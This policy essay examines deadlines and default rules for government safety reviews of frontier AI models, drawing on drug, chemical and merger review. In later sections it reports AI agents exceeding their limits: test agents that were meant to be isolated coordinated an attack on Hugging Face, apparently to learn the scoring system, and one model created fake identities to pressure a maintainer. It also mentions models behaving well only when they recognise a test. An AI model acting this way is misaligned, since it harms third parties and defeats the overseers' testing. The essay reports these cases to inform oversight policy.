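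Once a review has no idle time left, a tighter deadline reduces the time for actual work, and the last tasks are the easiest to cut. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff said they had to rush drug labels and lacked time to discuss applications. A drug can be worth approving and still hurt people if its label omits a dangerous interaction. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to consult its outside advisers about drugs that faced a deadline. In an AI review, the equivalent late work would be retesting a safeguard after the developer has changed it, or deciding which customers should get the model first.

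Deadlines can also pull staff away from work that has no deadline. An AI institute with three reviews due in the same month would probably postpone building new tests, and its next reviews would be worse as a result.

If the evidence is still unclear at the deadline, officials have to lean towards approval or refusal. Cohen and colleagues think drug regulators lean towards approval, because people can count approvals immediately, companies and patient groups press for them, and the harm from a bad drug may take years to emerge. But officials can also protect themselves by refusing. Carpenter and colleagues note that a refusal just before the deadline sends the work back to the company at little risk to the FDA's reputation. Both studies cover only approved drugs, so neither could detect good drugs that the FDA turned down because it had run out of time.

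A security agency reviewing AI models might be tempted to refuse approval if it expected to be blamed for the next large cyberattack, while a commerce department under pressure from companies might be tempted to grant it. The law can also decide the outcome in advance by specifying whether a missed deadline counts as approval or refusal.

### How long should testing last? An illustration

A simple model shows what a deadline trades away. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

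Suppose a new AI model has one serious fault, and testers have a constant chance of finding it, at a rate of r per week. The chance that they have found it by time t is then 1 − exp(−rt). If r is 0.2, the chance is about 33% after 14 days, 58% after 30 days and 92% after 90 days. Cutting a review from 90 days to 30 therefore raises the chance of missing the fault from 8% to 42%.

Those percentages favour long reviews because they leave out the cost of waiting. Let D be the expected harm without any review, which is the chance that the fault exists multiplied by the damage it would do after release. Let c be the cost of each week of delay. If the developer can fix any fault the testers find, the expected total cost of a review lasting t weeks is

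D × exp(−rt) + c × t

The best length is the point at which another week of testing prevents exactly as much harm as the delay costs:

t = ln(rD/c) / r

If rD is smaller than c, waiting costs more than it saves from the start, and the best length is zero.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault that would cause $1 billion of damage, so that D is $100 million, and each week of delay costs $10 million. At first, testing removes $20 million of expected harm a week, twice the cost of waiting. After 24 days, half of the expected harm is gone and the rate has fallen to $10 million a week, equal to the cost of waiting, so the review should stop. The table gives the best review length for other values, with r still at 0.2.

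| Expected harm without review | Delay costs $2 million a week | Delay costs $10 million a week | Delay costs $20 million a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 81 days | 24 days | 0 days |
| $400 million | 129 days | 73 days | 49 days |

The best review length ranges from zero to more than four months, although the testers are equally good in every case. Each doubling of expected harm adds about 24 days, except where the best length starts at zero. A single deadline for all models would be too long for some and too short for others.

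If the testers in the $100 million example doubled their rate to 0.4 a week, the best review length would still be 24 days, but their chance of finding the fault within those 24 days would rise from 50% to 75%. If their rate halved to 0.1, they would be too slow to justify any delay. A legislature that wants a short review to be worthwhile should therefore fund a capable reviewer before debating the number of days.

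Real testing differs from the formula in three ways. Evaluators may spend their first days getting access to the right checkpoint and find almost nothing, which makes very short reviews worse than the formula implies. They also tend to find the easy faults first, so they find fewer in later weeks. Some faults may be impossible to find with the access they have. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, evaluators could have almost no chance of finding the faults it hides this way, and 90 days of the same tests would be little better than 30.

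### The costs of delay

Opponents of slow review argue that the public notices the victims when a regulator approves a dangerous drug, because they can be identified and can sue, but overlooks the people who die waiting for a good drug to be approved. Those people usually never learn that it could have helped them. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours free markets, adds that expensive and lengthy approval leads companies to develop fewer new drugs.

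*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay against delay in medicine, makes the same argument using older research. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work had slowed new medicines without measurably improving safety. A year later William Wardell described a "drug lag" between the United States and other developed countries. Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work, but an analysis cited in the essay puts the best figure for pancreatic cancer at 24% to 28%, because patients have so little to lose.

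The equivalent argument for AI begins with the benefits people would lose while a model is under review. A better model might help a researcher find a treatment or a small company write software it could not otherwise afford. But most users already have the previous model, so they would lose only the improvement during a month's delay. A patient whose disease has no treatment has no such fallback. The loss per user will usually be smaller than in medicine, although it would be spread over many more people.

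Sacks and Trump argued against a long window mainly by citing competition with China. American companies could lose customers if a review holds back only their models. The review would also prevent less harm if a foreign developer released an equally dangerous model during the wait, because attackers could use that one. In the formula, D would be smaller and c larger, and both favour a shorter review. The argument is strongest when a foreign rival is only weeks behind, but it is weak when the American model can do something dangerous that no other model can, which is also when a review matters most.

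Delay can also harm security directly. A model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who repair them, and they lose time if they have to wait for the public release. But a government can give these defenders early access without shortening the review before public release, as the June order does with its "trusted partners" stage. Early access carries some risk, because each additional partner is another place the model could leak from.

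Delay also costs developers sales, since 30 days can be a large part of the time before a rival releases something better. The public loses less than the developer does, because many customers will buy a competing product in the meantime. A legislature that used a developer's own estimate of its losses as c would therefore set too short a deadline.

### How far the findings apply to AI

The bunching result should carry over best to AI because it depends on ordinary incentives, not on anything specific to medicine. If officials lose money or face public criticism for a late decision, they will finish just before the deadline. An FDA reviewer who hurries in the last two months of a ten-month review has already had eight months with the evidence, but an AI evaluator with a 30-day limit may be hurrying from the first day.

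The size of the safety effect at the FDA does not apply directly to AI. A shorter deadline gives the FDA less time to consider the same evidence from the company's trials, but AI evaluators have to gather much of the evidence themselves, so they would run fewer tests. The same cut in time would therefore probably do more damage in AI, although more computing power can make up for some of the lost time.

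Patent examination resembles AI review in that an examiner searches for an earlier invention that would defeat the application, much as an AI tester searches for a fault. Both can easily find nothing when time is short. The institutions are otherwise very different. Patent examiners mostly work alone on large numbers of routine applications, while AI institutes put a team on each of a few models. Someone can also challenge a bad patent in court later, whereas a serious mistake in AI review could do its damage within days.

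The consequences of a rushed approval also depend on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can still repair it after release, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. The same 30-day deadline is much riskier for a model with published weights, because the developer cannot repair copies that others have downloaded.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a remedy for rushed drug approvals that might also suit AI models running on a developer's own computers. Regulators would put drugs approved in a busy period into a "holding tank" and examine them again before final clearance. An AI reviewer could allow limited customer access to a model approved in the last days of its review window, then repeat the most doubtful tests before general release. The second review would also need a time limit, or developers would soon regard it as an extension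 of the first.

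## What should happen when the deadline passes without a decision?

If the reviewer misses the deadline for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the best rule is probably one short extension with published reasons, then a limited release that a public body can reverse. If the developer wants to publish the model's weights, the release should wait for a decision, because nobody can recall the copies.

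US law contains examples of both defaults. Companies may complete a merger or start a drug trial if the government has not objected in time. Until 2016 they could start making a new chemical on the same terms. Congress then required a finding on every new chemical, and most reviews have since run far past the legal limit.

### The options and their incentives

A default rule affects a review even when the reviewer finishes on time, because both sides know what will happen if it does not.

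| If the reviewer is late | Effect on the reviewer | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | Has to object in time or lose the chance | Gains if the review runs out of time |
| Automatic refusal | Can avoid a hard decision by doing nothing | Has a reason to supply full evidence early, but pays for the reviewer's delays |
| One extension with reasons | Gets more time but must explain why | Faces a longer wait of known length |
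| Limited release under conditions | Can keep testing while a few customers use the model | Gets some sales and has a reason to cooperate until full release |
| Fee refund | Loses money, if it depends on fees | Gets money back but still needs a decision |
| Report to the legislature | Risks criticism and perhaps its budget | Gets no direct relief |

A refund or a report does not determine whether the product may go on sale, so a law that uses either also needs one of the other rules. Under NEIMA, the 2019 nuclear act, the NRC must explain the delay to Congress if a reactor's safety evaluation falls more than 180 days behind schedule, but the reactor stays unlicensed. Likewise, a law that allows an extension still has to specify what happens when the extra time runs out.

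### Mergers

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may close the deal.

An agency that wants to investigate further sends a "second request" for documents and data, which it does in only a few per cent of cases. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied, after which they may close the deal unless a federal court has stopped them.

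Under this default, the agencies must choose their cases early and persuade a judge before they can block a deal. But companies often give the agencies extra time, because an agency that has run out of time may send a second request or sue. Some companies withdraw their notice and refile it, which starts a new 30 days, and others sign agreements not to close before a certain date.

A merger does not become lawful when the waiting period ends, and the agencies can still sue to undo it. In 2021 the FTC began sending some companies letters warning that its investigations were still open and that companies that merged anyway would do so at their own risk. Undoing a merger is difficult once the companies have combined their staff and factories, so the power to sue later is a weak substitute for a decision on time.

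### Human drug trials

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives them, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". An ethics committee also has to approve the trial.

The FDA can impose a hold if the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable risk or the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. It must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company has given a complete answer to the objections, the FDA has 30 days to reply. If it misses that deadline, the trial stays on hold, so the default switches from permission to refusal once an official has identified a specific problem.

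A company may start a drug's first trial if the FDA misses its deadline, but it may not market the drug on that basis. The first trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers whom doctors watch closely, and the FDA can stop it at any time. A drug on general sale may reach millions of people before anyone notices a rare side effect.

An AI law could copy this arrangement. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the developer could give the model to a small group of monitored customers, but general release would still need a decision. GPT-5.6 went first to about 20 companies in June, so this kind of limited release is practical for at least some models.

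### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes or imports a new chemical. Under the original rule, the company could start production 90 days later unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a risk determination on about 20% of submissions. It "dropped" the other 80% from further review, presumably after staff had screened them, and let them go to market.

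Congress reversed the default in June 2016, so a company now has to wait, even if the deadline passes, until EPA makes a finding on the chemical's risk and imposes any restrictions the finding requires. The company still sends a notice, and EPA checks that it is complete before the 90-day review begins. EPA can extend the review by up to 90 days in total if it publishes its reasons, and the company can challenge the extension in court.

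Most reviews have since taken more than twice the legal limit. The table uses figures from GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) for ordinary new chemicals, grouped by the year EPA finished the review. The last column combines chemicals that EPA restricted with a few it held back until the company did more tests.

| Year | Finished within 90 days | Took over 180 days | Restricted or held back |
|---|---|---|---|
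| 2016 (from 22 June) | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| 2017 | 7% | 53% | 88% |
| 2018 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 14% | 69% | 18% |
| 2020 | 8% | 70% | 45% |
| 2021 | 6% | 71% | 58% |
| 2022 (to 16 May) | 0% | 90% | 80% |

The 2016 figures look good mainly because they cover only six months, so few long reviews could have finished.

A backlog formed soon after the change. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, reported that the backlog fell within months from 300 cases to fewer than 150, but later cases piled up. In May 2022, EPA had not finished with 10% of the notices it received in 2018. At a House hearing in January 2026, an executive of the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, testified that over 80% of active reviews had passed 90 days and 60% had lasted more than a year, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Those percentages exaggerate the typical delay, because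 quick reviews drop off the active list while slow ones stay on it.

EPA also restricted more chemicals. It completed about 1,200 of these reviews between June 2016 and May 2022, and 56% ended in restrictions or a demand for tests before production. Under the old rule, it had made a determination on only about a fifth of submissions. It banned none of the 1,200, but companies withdrew 380 notices of various kinds during the same period, some perhaps because they expected an unfavorable decision.

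The share of chemicals with restrictions fell from 88% in 2017 to 18% in 2019, although the statute had not changed. The drop must be due to EPA's policies or to differences between the chemicals. A default rule can force an agency to make a finding, but the finding depends heavily on who runs the agency and how they read the law.

### How much of the delay came from the new default?

Congress changed more than the default in 2016, so the before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the default's effect. EPA also had to make about five times as many determinations per notice, while its budget requests for the programme stayed roughly level for six years. In June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had only two human health assessors. EPA told GAO that lack of staff was the main reason for the delays. GAO agreed that staffing mattered but also faulted EPA's workforce planning.

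The number of notices has fallen, which should have made the work easier. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* records 589 in the 2015 financial year, and GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) records 192 in 2024, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same types of notice. Higher fees may explain part of the fall. EPA raised the fee from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, and submissions in 2019 were about half the 2018 rate, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023).

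Reviews of new industrial microbes are a useful check, because they have the same 90-day limit and also need a finding from EPA. In every full year from 2017 to 2021, EPA finished between 73% and 97% of them on time. It completed 159 from June 2016 to May 2022 and restricted only one. Microbes are a smaller and perhaps simpler caseload than chemicals, but EPA's record with them shows that an agency can meet a deadline without the threat of automatic release. The new default probably did not cause the delays in chemical reviews by itself, but it meant that companies had to wait however long an understaffed office took.

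The wait could harm the public too. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review can keep a more dangerous product in use. In GAO's 2025 interviews, 16 of 19 manufacturers reported delays, and six said the process gave existing chemicals a competitive advantage. GAO did not check all the companies' claims, and the sample was too small to represent the industry. An environmental group told GAO in 2023 that companies could shorten reviews by sending complete information at the start. EPA had found that late or missing data often forced it to redo its assessments. The prospect of an indefinite wait evidently did not make every company send complete evidence.

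The new default also did not free reviewers from pressure to approve. *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process*, published in Chemical Processing, reports that the advocacy group PEER has accused EPA managers of altering risk assessments to get chemicals onto the market. If the accusation is true, an overloaded reviewer can make the same kind of rushed decision under a refusal default as under a release default.

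### Extensions and refunds that went unused

EPA's formal extension resembles the one Khan suggests for AI. EPA told GAO that it had used it only once since 2016, in response to a partial government shutdown. In almost every other late case, the company had "voluntarily" suspended the 90 days, so EPA did not consider the deadline missed.

A suspension needs only the company's consent, while a formal extension requires published reasons and can be challenged in court. Companies have little choice but to agree, because a quick decision on incomplete evidence could mean heavy restrictions. Even before the law changed, some companies suspended reviews after the EPA found that their chemicals might pose an unreasonable risk (EPA, 2016). Agreements by merging companies to delay closing their deal have a similar effect. Under either default, a reviewer that can impose burdens on a company can usually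 get more time than the statute allows.

The suspensions probably also explain why refunds have put so little pressure on EPA. The agency promises a full refund when it misses the review period, unless the company unduly delayed the process, but suspended time doesn't count toward that period. According to National Law Review, EPA expected for its 2024 fee rule to give full refunds on only 11 notices. Those refunds would total about $315,000, compared with $7.7 million in fees for new-chemical work.

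In January 2026, House Republicans proposed changes to chemical law that would make it harder for EPA to ask for more time, according to Borst (2026), in *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*. EPA would also have to assign a health assessor within ten days, meet the company within 30 days, and explain any missed deadline. The first two requirements would reveal a stalled review well before day 90, which is more useful than an explanation afterwards. In March, the Senate held a hearing on a very different draft, according to the law firm Wiley's *Proposed TSCA Amendments*.

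An AI law with a limited extension would need to close the same loophole. It could allow the clock to stop only while the developer owes the reviewer specific information, and require the reviewer to announce publicly that it has stopped. Otherwise developers could "agree" to wait for months, and the reviewer would never need to use a 14-day extension.

### The dispute over OpenAI's late-review clause

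OpenAI's blueprint applies the old chemical default to a weaker kind of review, in which CAISI could not block a release even if it finished on time. The text that Khan reproduces would let developers deploy "without penalty" if CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". The testing duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. The blueprint does not specify who would decide when CAISI had reached that point, or whether the duty would lapse if CAISI later lost its staff.

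OpenAI's clause also has no exception for delays that the developer causes. A company that answered questions slowly could use up the reviewer's time and then release the model anyway. EPA's refund policy has such an exception, and lawmakers could easily add one to the clause.

Khan objects that the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". She points out that the blueprint relies on disclosure and liability instead of a veto, and that neither can undo a catastrophe. She proposes either funding CAISI in line with its workload or replacing automatic release with a limited extension. She accepts that OpenAI's design serves a legitimate purpose by keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers.

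The best argument for OpenAI's clause is that a reviewer can block a product by doing nothing. An underfunded agency may do this without meaning to, as EPA's four-year-old cases suggest. A hostile one could do it deliberately. The company would find inaction harder to challenge than a written refusal, and officials would not have to defend their reasons. If the model can be released once the deadline passes, officials must state an objection before then or allow the release.

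Some people who want more testing also accept a time limit. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi finds it hard to object to mandatory testing if it has a time limit and does not block release by itself. He expects that a sufficiently alarming result would lead the government to act anyway, and that the major developers would cooperate. He may be right about tests that finish, but if CAISI runs out of time, it may have no alarming result to report.

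Both defaults give someone a reason to interfere with the reviewer's budget. Under automatic release, opponents of testing can defeat the law by cutting CAISI's staff. Under automatic refusal, the same cuts would delay every new model. Developers would then have a strong reason to lobby for a well-funded reviewer, but opponents of AI would have a reason to support the cuts. A limited extension reduces what either side can gain, as long as it does end. Khan does not specify what should happen after the extension, which ought to depend on whether the release can be reversed.

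### Hosted models and published weights

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can add a filter, suspend an account or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Once the developer has published a model's weights, other people can run copies and remove the safeguards. Khan notes that the developer also can no longer see incidents, so the reporting duties in OpenAI's blueprint would not work for open-weight models.

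Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would let attackers do $50 million of damage a week. The reviewer has missed the deadline and needs two more weeks, after which it will certainly find any flaw and the developer will fix it. Waiting would cost the public $10 million a week in lost benefits, or $20 million in total.

If the developer releases a hosted model at the deadline and repairs it two weeks later, the expected damage is 10% × $50 million a week × 2 weeks, or $10 million, which is less than the cost of waiting. If it publishes the weights and attackers use them for a year, the expected damage is 10% × $50 million a week × 52 weeks, or $260 million. Waiting is far cheaper in that case, even though the model, the flaw and the reviewer are the same.

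Releasing the hosted model is better than waiting only because the damage builds up slowly. If the flaw led to a single $1 billion attack within the first two weeks, the expected damage would be $100 million, and waiting would be better for the hosted model too. Attackers can also keep whatever a hosted model has already given them, such as working malicious code. Even a hosted model should therefore stay limited to a small group of vetted customers until the reviewer has finished if it shows early signs of severe danger.

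Whether a release can be reversed also depends on legal authority. Under OpenAI's blueprint, if CAISI finished its review a week late and found a serious danger, it would have no authority to make the developer withdraw the model. A law that allows release at the deadline also needs to authorize a stop order, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, and the reviewer has to keep testing after the deadline.

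A reviewer could still delay the publication of weights indefinitely, so it should have a deadline, and a court should be able to order it to decide. Meanwhile, the developer could offer a hosted version, which would give many users most of the benefit. Researchers who need to examine the weights, and companies that cannot send their data to an outside service, would still have to wait. The case for making them wait is weak if someone has already published an equally capable model.

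## When does the clock start, and what if the model changes during review?

The review period should start when the reviewer has working access to the version the developer plans to release. If the developer later changes the model significantly, the reviewer should get a guaranteed minimum time with the new version. Without rules on both points, a 30-day limit could leave the reviewer with two days of useful testing, or keep the developer waiting for months.

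Executive Order 14409 counts its 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners, so the developer can move the whole window by changing that date. The Federal Register text has no provision for a model that changes while the government is testing it.

### Clock-start rules for reactors, drugs and mergers

According to NRC guidance, the technical review of a reactor begins only after staff have checked that the application is complete and docketed it. Staff can also turn away an application that is too technically weak to review. The NRC expected this step to encourage better applications and reduce the number of questions staff would have to ask later.

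The NRC says the check generally takes up to 30 days, but it can take much longer. Entergy applied to build a reactor at Grand Gulf on 27 February 2008, and staff docketed the application 50 days later, according to the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the Combined License Application for Grand Gulf*. The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the Combined License Application for Nine Mile Point* shows a 73-day gap between the same two steps for a similar project. A review time counted from docketing leaves out this period.

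The FDA has 60 days after receiving a drug application to decide whether the application is complete enough to file, and it can refuse. For most drugs with a new active ingredient, the ten-month review goal starts only at the end of the 60 days, so the company waits about a year. If the company submits a major amendment during the review, such as the report of a large new clinical trial, the FDA can move its goal back by three months, but only once in each review cycle.

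Merging companies can restart the clock themselves by withdrawing their notice and refiling it. The buyer can do this once without paying a second fee, if it refiles within two business days and the deal has not changed materially. The companies lose up to a month, but the agency may clear the deal in the extra time instead of sending a second request.

Either starting point for an AI review could be abused. If the clock starts when the developer files, the developer can file before the model is ready and use up the reviewer's time. If it starts when the reviewer accepts the filing, an overloaded reviewer can delay acceptance and still claim to have met every deadline. The FDA's 60-day limit on acceptance addresses the second problem. That limit is about a sixth of the year that a new drug waits, and a sixth of a 30-day AI review is five days. An AI law could therefore give the reviewer five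 days to accept a submission or list what is missing, and treat silence as acceptance.

To keep developers from filing too early, the law would have to define a complete submission. The submission should include the version intended for release, a version with the safeguards off, and answers to the reviewer's standard questions. Without such a definition, METR's two-week test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could count as only one week, because METR learned which checkpoint was final a week after receiving the first one.

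### How much a new checkpoint can differ

In spring 2026, UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI reported that the first version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second exercise that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

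Ten attempts are too few to show how much the model improved. If the two checkpoints were equally good at the first exercise, the newer one would still be at least this far ahead about 18% of the time by chance.

Other tests also favour the newer version, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests into one index in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On that index, the early version of Mythos Preview scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead of the recent trend. The later version was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The difference between the two versions was therefore very roughly four months of progress at the recent rate.

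Anthropic's partners received the later version on 7 April, according to Epoch AI, and The Decoder also reports that partners got this version. UK AISI's first published results therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use outside Anthropic. There may be similar gaps for GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because outside evaluators also tested early versions of those models.

A later version can also be safer. Anthropic tested newer models in a simulation of an incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. These are Anthropic's own figures, and UK AISI could not check the improvement before release because Anthropic did not give it the new model. A rule that restarted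 the review clock for every new version would have delayed this one too.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

A developer can change what a model does without retraining it, most obviously by adjusting its safeguards. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to approved organisations both with its standard safeguards and with relaxed ones. The two versions could present very different risks even if their weights were identical.

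The amount of computing a customer can use also matters. In its shorter cyber tests, UK AISI limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. It allows up to 100 million tokens in the network exercises and thinks performance would improve further with more. A developer that raised its customers' limits after a review could give attackers a more capable tool without changing the model's weights.

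New tools and operating modes can have a similar effect. GPT-5.6 has an "ultra" mode in which it divides its work among several subagents. A reviewer that had tested only the ordinary mode would not know what the model could do in ultra mode.

Even rewording a model's instructions can change its behavior. In UK AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets far less often when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Developers can rewrite a product's standing instructions, called a system prompt, in minutes, and a careless edit could remove a restriction that had improved the test results.

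### A new checkpoint on day 20

Suppose a review lasts 30 days and the developer sends a new checkpoint on day 20. The last column below estimates the chance of finding a serious fault that only the new version has, using the testing rate of 0.2 a week from the earlier illustration.

| Rule | Review ends | Time with the new version | Chance of finding the new fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | Day 30 | 10 days | 25% |
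| 10-day extension | Day 40 | 20 days | 44% |
| Full reset | Day 50 | 30 days | 58% |

Work on the old version is still useful, because the testers have already built their software and may have found faults that both versions share. A full reset of the clock therefore often gives them more time than they need, but without any reset they have very little time to look for anything new.

A developer could exploit the first rule by submitting a weak early checkpoint on day 1 and replacing it on day 28. The reviewer would then have only two days with the model the public would use. A fixed ten-day extension would help only a little, since the reviewer would still have 12 days.

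The full reset would punish honest developers. A company that found a flaw in its safeguards on day 28 and repaired it at once would have to wait until day 58 to release the model. It would have a strong reason to keep quiet, release on day 30 and repair the flaw afterwards. A reviewer running late could also ask for a small change on day 28 and gain another month. With repeated changes, the review might never end.

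A better rule would guarantee a minimum time to review the final version. Let L be the normal review length in days, d the day the last material change arrives, and m the guaranteed minimum. The review ends on day L or day d + m, whichever is later. If L is 30 and m is 20, a change on day 5 causes no delay, because 25 days remain. A change on day 20 moves the end to day 40, as in the table, and a change on day 28 moves it to day 48.

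Developers would gain nothing by submitting an unfinished model under this rule, because the 20 days would start only when the finished model arrived. The reviewer could still gain time by demanding changes, so each requested change should add only the days needed to rerun the tests it affects. A developer that kept sending new checkpoints would delay its own release, but it would also take up the reviewer's staff time. The law could let the reviewer move such a developer behind companies whose models were ready.

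### Which changes should count as material

Computing power is the easiest measure to apply. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used in any "substantial" modification towards its threshold for covering a model. It would give a new Commerce official 180 days to write criteria for which modifications are substantial, according to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the consultant Michelle De Mooy argues that computing power should serve only as a first screen, because further training that uses little of it can change what a model does. Measuring the computing power used in training also misses changes that involve no training, such as a new tool or a weaker filter.

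The reviewer could instead measure the effect of each change by running the same automated tests on both versions, but small samples are unreliable. If the old version's true success rate were 30% and the new one's 60%, the reviewer would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With exercises as long as UK AISI's network attacks, that could be a lot of work just to decide whether more is needed. A fixed set of tests would also miss any new danger it did not cover.

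Assigning the burden of proof by type of change would be more practical. The law could presume that a change is material if the developer has retrained the weights, weakened a safeguard, added a tool, raised the computing limit or offered the model to a much wider group. The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence. A stricter filter would be presumed immaterial unless the reviewer had a specific reason to doubt that. The changed model should always be compared with the version the reviewer tested, since otherwise a developer could make a large change in small steps.

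The FDA settles some of these questions in advance for AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

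A frontier developer could file a similar plan for updating filters or fixing software bugs. Such a plan would work less well for new checkpoints, because developers often cannot predict what further training will do to a model, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use to test the result against.

### The GPT-5.6 rollout

OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, about a month after it first briefed officials and before the framework under the June order existed. It told the public to expect a broad release "in the coming weeks". Axios reported that the government supported this plan unless the "additional testing period" raised concerns, but nobody specified how long that period would last.

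OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for ways around its safeguards. Human testers were to continue for two more weeks, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the restrictions reported that CAISI ran further tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

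The government's review lasted 13 days if it began with the limited preview, and about six weeks if it began with the first briefings. Under the text of the order, the 30-day window would have ended on 26 June, when the model went to partners, so CAISI's later tests would have fallen outside it. Each count is defensible, so OpenAI could not have shown that the government had exceeded a 30-day limit.

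It is also unclear what ended the restrictions. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. If the official was right, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 27 June, but it had limited the release at the government's request and waited until after the extra tests.

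The product may also have changed during the review. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would use feedback from the preview to reduce unnecessary blocks and delays. A filter adjusted to block less legitimate work may also stop fewer attacks, and no published rule required CAISI to repeat its tests after such a change.

De Mooy cites the episode as evidence that the rules did not define when the clock starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it expires. She wants a maximum period and a closed list of possible outcomes, each with written reasons, ranging from permission to proceed to a restriction under a named legal power. A closed list would at least have shown whether OpenAI was waiting for a decision.

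Officials may have settled these points in the framework they completed in August, but the White House has no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Submitting that late would leave less room for the model to change during the 30 days, but also less time for the developer to repair a serious fault without postponing its launch.

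### Should the clock start before internal use?

Some of the worst AI incidents of 2026 happened before any public release. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring system worked. A review that began 30 days before release might not yet have started, and testing one copy of the model might not have revealed how hundreds would cooperate. De Mooy argues that model-by-model review has a blind spot because important abilities increasingly come from several models working together.

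The incidents in Anthropic's own cyber tests were smaller, and Anthropic found that each involved a single copy of Claude. The company also noted that its released products have safeguards that those tests lacked. This is reassuring about customers' use, but it means a model can be more dangerous inside a company than after release, so a reviewer that examined only the finished product would see the safer version.

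Testing by the reviewer carries the same risk. In the 2026 test in which an agent submitted malicious code to a real project, UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. eWeek reported that researchers counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A law that required more testing before internal use but set no rules for containing the models could therefore cause some of the accidents it was meant to prevent.

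Several proposals cover developers' internal use of their models. Besides allowing emergency orders against internal use, the FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish how they decide on it and report any catastrophic risk it creates. Amodei's November outline would go further, adding a risk assessment before internal use and possibly a waiting period. The August framework may restrict internal use more narrowly. Axios reported that the government would keep models in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that "employees" would have limited access during the 30 days. The report does not specify whose employees, but if they are the developer's, the review would restrict some internal use.

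Requiring a full review before any internal use would be unworkable. Developers run new checkpoints throughout training, often to find out whether they are safe, and a 30-day wait for each one would stop the work. The trigger should be narrower, such as the first time a model with advanced cyber abilities gets tools and a possible route to the internet. The developer should then have to show that it has isolated the test network, records what the agents do and can shut them all down. An inspector could check these precautions in days, and the full review could still be left until the release version.

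Publishing a model's weights should trigger a separate review, even if the reviewer has already cleared a hosted version of the model. The August framework instead excludes open models, according to Axios.

Rules on internal use are harder to enforce than rules on release, because outsiders can see when a product goes on sale but not when a company's engineers begin to use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers' private evaluators might notice unreported use in company records. Smaller developers would not need an evaluator, so the government would depend mostly on what they chose to report.

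## Should lower-risk models get a faster route?

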